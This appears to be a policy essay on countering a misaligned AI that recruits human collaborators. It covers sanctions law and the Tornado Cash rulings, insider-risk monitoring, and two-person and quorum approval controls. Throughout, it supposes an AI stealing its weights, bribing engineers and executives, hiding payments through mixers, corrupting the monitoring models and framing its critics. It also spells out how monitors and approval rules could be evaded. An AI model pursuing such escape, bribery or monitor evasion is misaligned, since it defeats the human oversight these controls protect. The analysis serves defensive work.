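OFAC has tried once to list software that runs by itself, a mixer called Tornado Cash. A mixer hides who is paying whom, and this one is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. A user deposits, say, 100 units of the currency ether in a shared pool and receives a secret key. Anyone with the key can later withdraw 100 units to a different wallet. Because many people use the pool, an observer can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. In 2020, the developers permanently gave up their power to change or remove the pools, so nobody could switch them off anymore.

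OFAC listed Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022) calls the listing the first designation of a "non-entity software protocol". Three months later, OFAC replaced it with one that described Tornado Cash as an organisation and named 53 blockchain addresses.

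Six users sued. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would target him if they traced the gift. A trial judge sided with the Treasury, but in November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit reversed the decision. In the court's opinion, Willett reasoned that the Act lets the President block property, that property must be something a person can own and keep others out of, and that the pools did not qualify because nobody could keep anyone out of them.

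The Treasury replied that its regulations count contracts and services as property. The court answered that a contract needs two parties, whereas a user of the pools deals only with code, and that a "service" here means human effort. Unlike the vending machine to which the trial judge had compared them, the pools have no owner who can shut them off. The court also observed that the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their money, since the pools kept running. It left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list.

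OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the government had argued that delisting would give the users everything they were entitled to and end the case, but the users wanted a judgment. On 28 April, the trial judge found the designation unlawful and barred the government from enforcing it, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025).

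Prosecutors have had more success against the developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those two charges. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that at a hearing in April, the judge asked whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. The prosecutor said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be.

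### What the ruling means for a rogue AI

An AI is easier to shut down than Tornado Cash was, because it runs on computers that somebody owns and its developer still has legal rights in the weights after a theft. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* argues that the court's reasoning would not protect software from sanctions if an organisation still has some control over it. The servers and weights would therefore probably count as property. It would be harder to settle whose property they were, because stolen weights may belong to an American company, with no foreign interest in them.

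The ruling could also narrow what OFAC may do about an AI's offers. OFAC's definition of property includes interests that are "present, future, or contingent", which seems wide enough to cover a promise of payment after the AI wins. But if a contract needs two parties, a promise from a system that is not a legal person may not count as a contract. Medical advice from an AI may also fall outside the definition of a service, if a service means human effort. The decision binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and no court has applied it to an AI.

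An AI could use an unalterable blockchain program to make a promise believable without a court. Suppose it puts $20 million in a program that releases the money to the engineer's wallet in two years. She can read the code and see the balance, so she no longer has to trust the AI to pay. If the program resembles the Tornado Cash pools, the Fifth Circuit's ruling suggests that OFAC cannot block the program itself. However, the AI would need the money in advance, and investigators could watch the program and wait for her to collect.

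Sanctions are much better suited to the AI's human partners than to its code. OFAC can sanction a foreign businessman who rents computers to the AI, along with his company, without anyone having to decide what an AI is, but someone has to find him first.

### Which AI is on the list?

OFAC would have to choose how to describe an AI on its sanctions list, and each choice has a weakness. A listed person is one individual with a name and a date of birth, but an AI can run as a thousand copies at once, change its weights, or write instructions for a different model to carry on its work.

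| What the list names | How the AI could avoid it | Who else it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The exact file of weights | Change one number in the file | Anyone lawfully using the same file |
| The model and everything derived from it | Hide where a copy came from | Every customer of the ordinary version |
| Known accounts and wallets | Open new ones | People it had already paid |
| Human partners and front companies | Recruit others | Their staff, customers and suppliers |

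*Illustrative comparison.*

Putting every copy of a model on a sanctions list may be fair if one copy tried to escape because of goals it acquired in training. The other copies probably have the same goals, whereas a criminal's relatives may be honest. But a copy may also have misbehaved because of its instructions or because somebody retrained it. The listing would then shut down a useful product over a fault that only one copy had.

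Legal scholars have begun to work on this problem for ordinary lawsuits. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes a "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to the people responsible for them, from a "thick" identity, which picks out the AI itself as a lasting unit that the law could influence. Sanctioning human partners requires only a thin identity, but putting the AI itself on a sanctions list requires something like a thick identity that survives copying and retraining.

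CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) summarizes a proposal for a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its human owners would have to disclose their identities. The summary argues that AIs need resources to act, above all computing power, and that authorities could see and confiscate an A-corp's resources. OFAC could list an A-corp as easily as any other company, although its powers would still be limited to cases involving foreign threats and interests.

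A misaligned AI that wanted to hide would not register, or would register with an honest-looking owner. The proposal would therefore help against it mainly if banks and cloud companies refused to deal with unregistered agents. An AI without a registered company would then need a human partner for every account and server, and any of those partners could report it. The rule that extends a freeze to companies owned by listed parties would not replace these refusals, because an AI legally owns nothing and a partner could hold all the shares in its front company.

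Agents that hire other agents complicate this further. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which one agent splits a request among specialised agents, often built by different companies. She argues that the liability rules now being written assume a single agent. Someone who asks an assistant to plan a holiday could end up paying a listed AI for a translation through a chain of three subcontractors. Under civil liability without fault, they could be liable for breaking sanctions even if they knew nothing about the payment.

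### Following a large payment

Governments are better placed to stop large payments than any other reward. A bank transfer of $10 million to an engineer would attract questions even if the sender was not on a sanctions list. Cryptocurrency is less private than its reputation suggests, because anyone can read the blockchain. As Willett explains, an observer who matches one wallet to a person can often find that person's other transactions.

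A mixer hides a payment only if enough other people use it. Suppose ether trades at $3,000 and the AI sends $10 million through a pool that accepts 100 ether at a time, which takes 34 deposits. If other people made only 50 deposits in the same weeks, investigators would have a good chance of connecting the 34 withdrawals. The AI could spread the deposits over years, but the engineer would then have to wait for her money and trust that the rest was coming.

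A frozen payment still belongs to its owner, and a government that wants to keep it must go to court for forfeiture. In the United States, a civil forfeiture case is brought against the property itself, as in *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*. This suits an AI's money because prosecutors don't have to convict anyone or show that the AI could own it. They do have to connect the money to a crime, and for cryptocurrency they also need the key to the wallet or the cooperation of an exchange that holds the funds.

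Seizing payments can greatly increase the amount an AI must offer to tempt an engineer. It can work even when the AI has approached her in secret, if the payment looks suspicious or comes from a known account. When the AI seems to be winning, the threat of seizure also weakens less than the threat of prison, because a bank can freeze the money within hours. But a bank manager who expected the AI to be in charge next year might let its payments through.

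### Rewards that no bank can stop

Small payments are much harder to catch. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, but a $200 transfer to a man who rents out a storage unit looks like millions of others. Sanctions have no minimum amount, so paying him from a listed account would still be illegal. But the bank could recognize the payment as illegal only if the account was on the list, and an AI hiring through gig platforms could use a new account for each job.

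An AI could promise to pay an engineer later, which gives a bank nothing to stop, or it could reward her with things it knows or can do. It might find the cause of her son's seizures after his doctors have failed to, write a paper that makes her famous in her field and let her put her name on it, or tell her which company's shares are about to rise. In the last case, she would invest her own savings through an ordinary broker, and the profit would come from the market. Sanctions would forbid her to accept at least some of these rewards from a listed AI, but only a record of her conversations or an unusual pattern of trades would reveal them.

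An AI with plenty of money might therefore offer recruits something other than cash, such as help with a sick child. Controls on payments would still make recruitment harder, because such offers wouldn't suit everyone, and someone with heavy debts needs cash. These controls would do little against an AI running on its developer's computers that had helped an engineer for months as part of its job. A government couldn't put that AI on a sanctions list without forbidding the company to use it.

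### The cost to everyone else

Nearly everyone who deals with a mixer's code or an AI agent has an ordinary reason for doing so. Money laundering accounted for just under a quarter of the funds sent to mixers in 2022. After the Tornado Cash designation, users with money in the pools had to ask OFAC for a licence before they could lawfully retrieve it. Listing a popular AI model could likewise leave hospitals, shops and government offices that had built their work around it needing a licence to keep using it. OFAC could issue a general licence giving them time to switch, but this would also give the AI more time to act.

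Banks would also stop many harmless payments by mistake. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI agents make 10 million payments a day and 10 of these serve a listed AI. A screening system that catches nine of the 10, and wrongly stops one harmless payment in a thousand, would hold up about 10,000 harmless payments every day. Staff would have to clear that backlog quickly and could easily miss the nine payments that serve the listed AI. Some banks might refuse to serve agents at all, which would hurt small firms more than it would hurt an AI with a willing human partner.

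A sanctions law for AI should therefore divide responsibility differently from the present law. Banks, cloud companies and large agent platforms should be liable without fault, because they can check a list automatically and this liability gives them a reason to do it well. Individuals should be liable only if they meet the knowledge test suggested earlier for the serious criminal offence. The law could also drop the requirement of a foreign threat. To keep a President from using it against opponents at home, it should cover only dealings with the declared system, and a judge should promptly review each declaration, as suggested earlier. Licences could protect researchers who had promised a system some reward for honesty.

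The Fifth Circuit also noted that a person might break sanctions just by receiving a payment, because anyone can send money to a blockchain wallet without its owner's consent. A listed AI could send $50 to each official responsible for shutting it down, then publish the transfers as evidence that the officials worked for it. The law should protect anyone who leaves such a payment untouched and reports it within a few days.

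## Insider-risk monitoring at AI companies

An AI might recruit an engineer by promising to pay her later or by helping with her sick son. A bank can freeze a transfer to her, but it cannot see that promise or help. Her employer might, because it decides which files she can open, keeps records of what she does and employs the people who know her best. An insider-risk programme uses this knowledge to vet, monitor and sometimes investigate an organisation's own staff. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) divides such programmes into checks made before trusting someone, measures that continue afterwards, and foundations such as leadership and security culture. Martin used to run the British government body that advises on this work, but he and Mercer concede that many insider-risk practices have only a limited basis in evidence.

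### Vetting

Employers usually start by checking an applicant's identity, qualifications, work history and criminal record. Stricter programmes also look at debts, associates and psychological vulnerabilities. AI companies already get applicants with false identities. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic warned investors before its shares began trading in November 2026 that people had sought jobs there under false names and that it expected more to try.

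Vetting would do less against a misaligned AI's collaborators, because most of them would probably meet the AI only after they were hired. This is largely true of human spies too, since most of the known insiders Martin and Mercer describe turned against their organisation after joining it. Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk, but security staff still have no reliable way to predict who will turn. If a company asked applicants whether they think an AI deserves its freedom, anyone who wanted the job in order to free one would lie, and the company might reject honest applicants who care about AI welfare but would never break a rule for it.

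### Limits on access

Limiting access protects a company without requiring it to predict who will betray it. If one person in a thousand would accept an AI's offer, cutting the number of employees who could steal the model weights single-handedly from 300, as in the earlier illustration, to 30 would reduce the chance that at least one of them would accept from 26 per cent to 3 per cent.

These limits tend to loosen over time. People often keep their old permissions when they change roles. Martin and Mercer point out that an AI might also persuade a systems manager to give it more access by claiming that it needs the access to do its work. A regular review can remove permissions that nobody uses, but it is less likely to catch the AI's request, because the request may come with a good reason.

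Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters, in a report republished by NDTV, that the company's controls had been so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could learn about its technology fairly easily. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The code's complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search through it. Three people also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models.

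OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separate under strict controls, that the shared code does not include model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One person said that a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. These accounts come from unnamed people or the company itself, and no independent audit has confirmed them. If the critics are right, a misaligned AI could have sought help from many more employees than it needed.

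### Money and travel

Governments commonly require people with access to secrets to report their debts, unusual income, foreign trips and foreign contacts. Some security specialists want AI companies to do something similar. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article about hiring insider-risk staff, cites the security chief of Verkada, a security company, who recommends background, financial and social-media checks for staff whose work affects national security, polygraph tests where necessary, and regular financial checks after they join.

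Financial checks can reveal a motive, such as gambling debts, or signs of payment, such as the house that Aldrich Ames bought with cash. Payments would be harder to notice at an AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic were each expected to seek valuations above $1 trillion when they went public, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Many longstanding employees could then buy a house with cash from selling their shares.

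Travel reports help to catch people who fly abroad to meet a handler. An engineer who takes instructions from the AI assistant on her laptop doesn't need to travel, unless those instructions include carrying a drive to another country.

### Logs and false alarms

AI companies are hiring investigators who need to know how to use several kinds of monitoring software. One kind centralizes security logs from across the company, another checks for sensitive data leaving the company, and a third checks for sudden changes in someone's behavior. The third kind typically models what is normal for an employee and for colleagues in similar jobs, then scores departures from it. Opening an unrelated project's files at three in the morning might raise an engineer's score, and an analyst would review the highest scores first.

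Collaborators are so rare that even a fairly accurate system will mostly flag loyal employees. The US National Research Council made this point about polygraphs in a 2003 report. It imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and compared a test set to catch most of the spies with one set to avoid false alarms.

| How the test is set | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
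|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

*Hypothetical results for 10,000 employees, from the National Research Council's 2003 report.*

On the polygraph's sensitive setting, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. The strict setting raises that share to about one in 20, but most of the spies pass. The same arithmetic applies to any test for something rare, including software that scans logs. If such software performed like the polygraph on its sensitive setting, an AI company with 2,000 employees, two of them collaborators, would flag about 320 loyal people.

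Combining tests can help a great deal. Suppose the 1,606 people who failed the sensitive test took a second one of the same accuracy, and those who failed again took a third. About five spies and 41 loyal employees would fail all three, which is better than the strict test, which flags two spies and 39 loyal employees. But this assumes that the tests' errors are unrelated. An engineer with a new baby may work odd hours, perform worse and borrow money, and so fail every test for the same innocent reason.

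An alert is a reason to look more closely at someone, but it is very weak evidence of guilt. Alerts about specific acts should be more useful than alerts about a person's general behavior. Many loyal employees behave oddly in any month, but very few have a reason to copy a full set of model weights to an unfamiliar machine. Software can also stop the copying while someone checks.

### Reports from colleagues

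Tips helped catch many of the spies in Herbig's study. They would matter even more against an AI that approached many people, because those who refuse may be the only ones who know about the approaches. In the earlier example of an AI that approaches staff at random, if half of those who refused reported it instead of one in 10, its chance of finding a helper before the first report would fall from about 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

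OpenAI trains its staff to expect approaches from outsiders. People familiar with the training told the Wall Street Journal that in one scenario, a spy brings a child to a playground, befriends an OpenAI employee there and asks about work. Company leaders have also warned that outsiders might offer employees money, eavesdrop on them in cafes or try to seduce them. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

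In all of these scenarios the recruiter is a person. A company could add one in which a coding assistant hints that an engineer will be rewarded for approving a request, and tell staff where to send the transcript. It should also make reporting routine. People will hesitate to report a friend who seems troubled if the friend is likely to be fired, and may be much more willing if the usual result is help with debt or a lighter workload. Someone who has already made a small mistake needs to know the terms of leniency before she will come forward.

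### Investigators and the OpenAI recording device

The companies have been recruiting people to follow up such reports. Anthropic recruited for 33 insider-risk positions in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI for 22, up from nine, according to figures from the recruitment-data firm Revelio Labs reported by Huxiu. It is unclear whether the figures count vacancies or hires, but they are small and growing fast. In early 2024 OpenAI wanted an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience. It now wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, for a base salary of up to $500,000.

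On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. The 27 October indictment charges him with intercepting conversations, not with stealing trade secrets or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), whose headline treats the allegations as fact. The maximum sentence is five years. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and has not yet been tried.

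The rest of the case against him consists of allegations. The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, but prosecutors say other cameras showed him nearby almost a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He was not authorised to enter the room. Prosecutors also say a chatbot account linked to his wife contained questions about how to build and hide recording equipment. In November they added that his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September, and that he had been in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

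The OpenAI engineer's lawyers deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government or stole secrets for it, and have described him as an overly curious tinkerer. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes that the original complaint does not establish that the Saudi government took part. A judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond in late November. Prosecutors quickly asked the court to reverse the order, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

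The recording allegedly went on for weeks, even though OpenAI expected spies. A routine check of the room uncovered it, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times. Prosecutors also say that Alfozan had repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with Saudi organisations. Those questions became evidence once investigators had a suspect. OpenAI says its models helped to identify him and that it has no indication that he took model weights, source code or customer data.

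In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. The conviction is firmer evidence that insiders steal AI technology. According to the US Department of Justice, the maximum sentence is 15 years for each count of economic espionage and 10 years for each count of trade-secret theft. Neither case involved an AI as recruiter.

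### Leaving the company

When an employee leaves, the company should close her accounts, recover her devices and check what she has copied recently. She still takes her knowledge with her, and she may have a grievance that makes her easier to recruit. AI staff often move between rival companies, which have already sued over files that employees allegedly took with them.

An escaped AI could also approach former employees and offer them money for information about password habits or the name of whoever approves access now. Few exit interviews would cover this. A company could give departing employees a contact for reporting such an approach, and make clear that it will treat them well if they report one.

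### When the recruiter is an AI

Recent work on insider risk has begun to treat AI systems as insiders. Martin and Mercer describe an AI that misuses the access an organisation has given it, and suggest that AI could also help a human insider avoid detection, for example by creating hidden channels for moving data. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), written mainly at the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that US government agencies should test and continuously monitor the models they use, much as they do their staff. It also finds that most existing insider-risk rules refer only to "a person" or to personnel.

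Neither work considers an AI that recruits an employee and acts with her. A company that has one team monitor its staff and another monitor its models could miss such a partnership. Suppose an engineer asks for extra storage on an outside server, and a week later a model schedules a backup to it. Each team might consider the event it sees routine. Someone needs to be able to read both sets of logs together in chronological order.

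An engineer may talk to an AI for six hours a day as part of her job. Software that looks for unusual contacts would not flag this, and the AI could persuade her gradually over months of ordinary requests to fix code.

Conversations in which an AI tries to recruit an employee often take place on the company's own systems, which can record them in full, whereas counterintelligence investigators rarely have a transcript of a recruitment. As a hypothetical example, if 5,000 employees each had 40 exchanges a day with an AI, and a monitoring program wrongly flagged one exchange in 10,000 as an offer or a threat, it would raise 20 false alarms a day, which a few people could review. The rate could be this low because explicit offers of money are very rare in ordinary work, while other possible warning signs, such as late nights and large downloads, are not.

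The record can miss conversations an engineer has with an AI on her own phone, through another company's product or under somebody else's name, as the prosecutors' claims about the account linked to Alfozan's wife suggest. It could also miss private messages from an escaped copy. Even a complete record might not expose hints or sincere persuasion, as Dassanayake and colleagues warned.

Monitoring may itself depend on AI. Anthropic's job advertisement for an insider-risk investigator requires the person to use Claude to speed up investigations. This is a sensible way to handle millions of log entries, but if the monitoring model shares the goals of a model that is recruiting helpers, it could fail to report the relevant conversations. It could also rank an innocent person as the top suspect, perhaps an engineer who had begun to distrust it. Investigators would be less likely to notice because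 they expect most alerts to be wrong. In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Martin and Mercer predict that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones because they can take in more information and are better at spotting patterns in it.

The programme's own files would also help a recruiter choose whom to approach, because they record employees' debts, divorces, complaints and disappointing reviews. The company should keep these files on systems that its advanced models cannot read.

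Martin and Mercer propose having models from different suppliers check one another, which makes a shared fault less likely. A company could also have people read a random sample of conversations, including ones the monitor marked harmless. It could plant fake offers to see whether the monitor reports them. The models under review must not be able to alter the logs. These measures may fail against a very capable system, but they make hiding an offer much riskier for the AI.

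### Privacy and dissent

A company that reads all its employees' conversations with AI will read about their illnesses, marriages and plans to leave, and perhaps their drafts of complaints about the company. It can reduce the harm by showing reviewers only the passages that the software flags, deleting the rest after a fixed period and telling staff plainly what it does. Some people will still stop asking the AI personal questions at work, and others will move those conversations to their own devices, where the company can't see them.

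Monitoring can also silence people who disagree with their managers. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at the beginning of October 2026 over alleged mishandling of confidential information, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*. Huxiu, citing foreign press reports, says that OpenAI's security team examined the researchers' personal phones during a leak investigation. The team found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher, though the messages were already gone.

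All three deny leaking. They wrote in an open letter that the abrupt dismissals were destroying the culture of openness OpenAI once valued. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the messages contained. Both sides could be partly right, because someone can break a confidentiality rule to discuss a safety problem.

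An earlier dispute of this kind involved Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2023 he wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company and shared it with some board members. OpenAI fired him in 2024, saying he had leaked information. He considers the dismissal politically motivated.

Such cases can make collaborators harder to detect, whoever is right about them. Safety researchers are among the people most likely to notice that a model is behaving strangely or that a colleague is protecting it. If they think an investigation could extend to their private phones and end their careers, some will keep their suspicions to themselves. A misaligned AI could make this worse by reporting its critics for small breaches of confidentiality. Investigators should therefore be especially careful when the person under suspicion has recently raised a safety concern, and someone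 outside her chain of command should review any decision to dismiss her.

California law partly protects whistleblowers at AI companies. Cybernews' *OpenAI hounds AI safety advocate over alleged link to Elon Musk* quotes Nathan Calvin of the non-profit Encode, who described the state's SB 53 as creating whistleblower protections at large AI companies. The law, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, including one caused by a model that evades its developer's control. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report internally.

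The special protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. They must report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, so telling a journalist or an outside researcher is not protected. An engineer in another role must rely on general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and a model's odd behaviour may not be illegal. Extending the protection to anyone who reports a suspected approach by an AI would burden a company little and make such reports more likely.

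### Who watches the executives?

An executive may be more useful to a misaligned AI than any engineer because he can grant access, postpone a shutdown, close an investigation or dismiss the investigator. Money may tempt him less if he is already rich, but an AI could offer him victory over a rival company or a place in history. It could also argue that the model is safe and that his security staff are overreacting, which he may already want to believe.

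Insider-risk programmes tend to be weak at the executive level. A recruiter of security staff quoted by Huxiu says that security teams have no veto and that executives do what they like. A former head of security at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery, estimates that 90 per cent of companies completely ignore the risk of someone compromising an executive. His figure is an impression rather than a measurement, but the incentive to ignore the risk is plain, since few people want to investigate whoever sets their salary.

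Some controls apply to senior staff. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to a Financial Times report that Constantin cites. Restricting the people who run the laboratory is harder. They could agree to have the same software review their conversations with AI systems and send alerts to a board committee that also appoints and dismisses the head of insider risk. OpenAI's board member Paul Nakasone, for example, formerly headed the National Security Agency and would know how to interpret such an alert.

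An AI might then try to recruit board members, who are few and rarely monitored. An outside body with a legal right to see the alerts would be harder to influence, though the company would have to trust it with many secrets. Requiring several people to approve the most dangerous acts is safer than relying on monitoring one powerful person.

### Monitoring against large and secret offers

Monitoring has an advantage over a fine or a prison sentence when the AI's offer is very large, because an access limit blocks an engineer equally well whether the AI has promised her $10,000 or $10 billion. Measures that only identify her afterwards lack this advantage, since a large enough offer can outweigh even certain capture. The company therefore needs to detect and investigate suspicious activity quickly. A three-week investigation may be fast enough to catch someone who bugs a meeting room, but an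 engineer could copy the weights in an afternoon. The AI could also bribe the investigator, so no one person should be able to dismiss an alert.

If a misaligned AI promises to pay an employee later, financial checks are nearly useless, except for showing the employee's debts. The main evidence is then the promise itself, and a company won't have that evidence if it keeps no record of what its models tell staff.

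An insider-risk programme can add most to the criminal law when an AI approaches an engineer in secret. If the AI makes its offer on a monitored system, the chance of detection may rise from close to zero to a level she has to take seriously. If the offer arrives on her own phone and she tells nobody, the chance stays close to zero unless her later conduct gives her away.

When the AI seems to be winning, monitoring software will keep recording and blocking activity unless the AI has taken control of it, but the people who read the alerts may become less reliable. An analyst who expects the AI to be in charge soon has a reason to mark a real alert as a false alarm, and this would not look suspicious because nearly all alerts are false alarms.

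## Approval rules that assume some operators are colluding

Acting alone, an analyst who expects the AI to win can dismiss a real alert, and an engineer with enough access can copy the weights. An AI company can change this by requiring several people to approve its most dangerous actions. Banks, armed forces and organisations that guard important cryptographic keys have had such rules for decades. Most of these rules guard against one thief or one careless person, but an AI that talks to every approver might win over several of them.

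### Pairs, separate duties and split keys

Under the two-person rule, an action needs two authorised people. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at almost the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one officer to reach both. Each must also know the procedure well enough to notice if the other departs from it. But the rule applies only to the people who carry out a launch, and the president can order one without anyone else's approval. An AI company would have a similar gap if it made engineers work in pairs but let its chief executive waive the rule.

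Separation of duties divides a process so that no single person can both do something and hide it. Nick Leeson traded futures for Barings Bank in Singapore and also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades, which let him hide losses that reached £827 million and destroyed the bank in 1995. Many banks also make staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks of leave each year, so that somebody else does their work and may find anything they have hidden.

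Quorum approval requires the consent of a set number of authorised people, such as three out of five. Software can enforce this, but an administrator might be able to override the software. Split keys reduce that danger by requiring a secret that no single person holds. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split such a secret. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, and the secret is the value of y when x is zero. A single point is consistent with every possible secret, so one holder learns nothing. Using a curve that takes three points to determine gives a quorum of three. Real systems apply the same principle with very large numbers and a special kind of arithmetic.

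Approval rules also need a reliable record of who approved what. In a tamper-evident record, each entry contains a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If somebody changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An independent party has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, or whoever controls the record could replace all of it without being detected.

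| Control | What it protects against | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | One person acting alone | The second person really checks, and is not working with the first |
| Separation of duties | One person doing something and hiding it | People in different roles do not cooperate |
| Quorum approval | Any group smaller than the quorum | Fewer people collude than the quorum requires |
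| Split keys | One administrator overriding the quorum | Nobody keeps a complete copy of the secret |
| Tamper-evident records | Somebody quietly rewriting what happened | An independent party keeps a copy and checks it |

### What security standards ask of AI companies

The best-known scale for the security of model weights has five levels. It comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 should stop the most capable governments.

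In March 2026 a non-profit task force that works with AI companies' security staff published a first draft of requirements for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Under the draft, companies would require two people to approve critical operations on their most sensitive models. At least one of them must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff, and split keys or approval software should enforce the rule. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the rooms that give access to these systems. The draft justifies this partly by the limits of private vetting, since a company that cannot be sure of any one employee should not rely on a single person.

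The draft repeats advice from NIST, the US standards agency, that organisations should consider rotating the people who share approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion. It classifies misaligned AI as a distinct form of insider threat but leaves measures specific to it for later versions.

Companies seem to be well short of level 5. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judged that companies did not yet meet level 3. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most leading companies are finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. The speaker adds that none of this is publicly stated.

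### The chance of finding two willing people

Suppose one person in 1,000 would accept the AI's offer, and a company has 3,000 staff, any two of whom can approve a dangerous action. The chance that at least two of them would accept is about 80 per cent. But if the company picks two people at random, the chance that both would accept is only one in a million. The two-person rule therefore protects the company far better when the company picks the pair at random than when the AI or its first collaborator chooses it.

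| Who can approve | Share who would accept | Chance that at least two would | Chance that at least three would | Chance that both of a random pair would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 staff | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 58% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 20 staff | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 20 staff | 1 in 20 | 26% | 8% | 1 in 400 |

*Illustrative values, assuming that each person's willingness is independent of everyone else's.*

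RAND advises companies to reduce the number of people who can access model weights, and the table shows why. However, a short list of approvers helps only if the AI cannot take advantage of it to make each person a much better offer. An AI with a fixed budget could offer each of 20 people 150 times as much as it could offer each of 3,000, and could study each of them closely. If that raised the share who would accept to one in 20, the chance that at least two of the 20 would accept would be 26 per cent.

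Pairing approvers at random makes a short list of approvers considerably safer, because two colluders can approve a request only if the company picks both of them. With 20 approvers there are 190 possible pairs. If two approvers are colluding and the company picks a new pair every day, they will be paired about once every 190 days, and a patient AI could wait for that day. The company would do better to pick the pair only after a request arrives. If either person refuses, the request should go to an investigator rather than to a new pair.

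The figures in the table depend heavily on the assumption that approvers decide independently. Suppose instead that nobody would normally accept, but that once in 500 times a shared event, such as a rumour that the AI has already won, gives each approver a separate 50% chance of accepting. On average, one person in 1,000 still accepts. But a random pair now accepts once in 2,000 times, 500 times as often as before, and adding a third approver only halves the risk. Friends, couples and members of the same resentful team may also change their minds together, so a company should avoid pairing them.

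Requiring a second helper also makes the AI more likely to be reported. In the earlier example, an AI that approached staff at random had about a 1 per cent chance of finding one helper before anyone reported it. Its chance of finding two was about 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or one in 10,000.

### Paying for decisive votes

An AI could also make each approver an offer that depends on what the others do. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider who can make such offers may control a committee's decision at almost no cost. The paper discusses legislatures, company boards and central banks.

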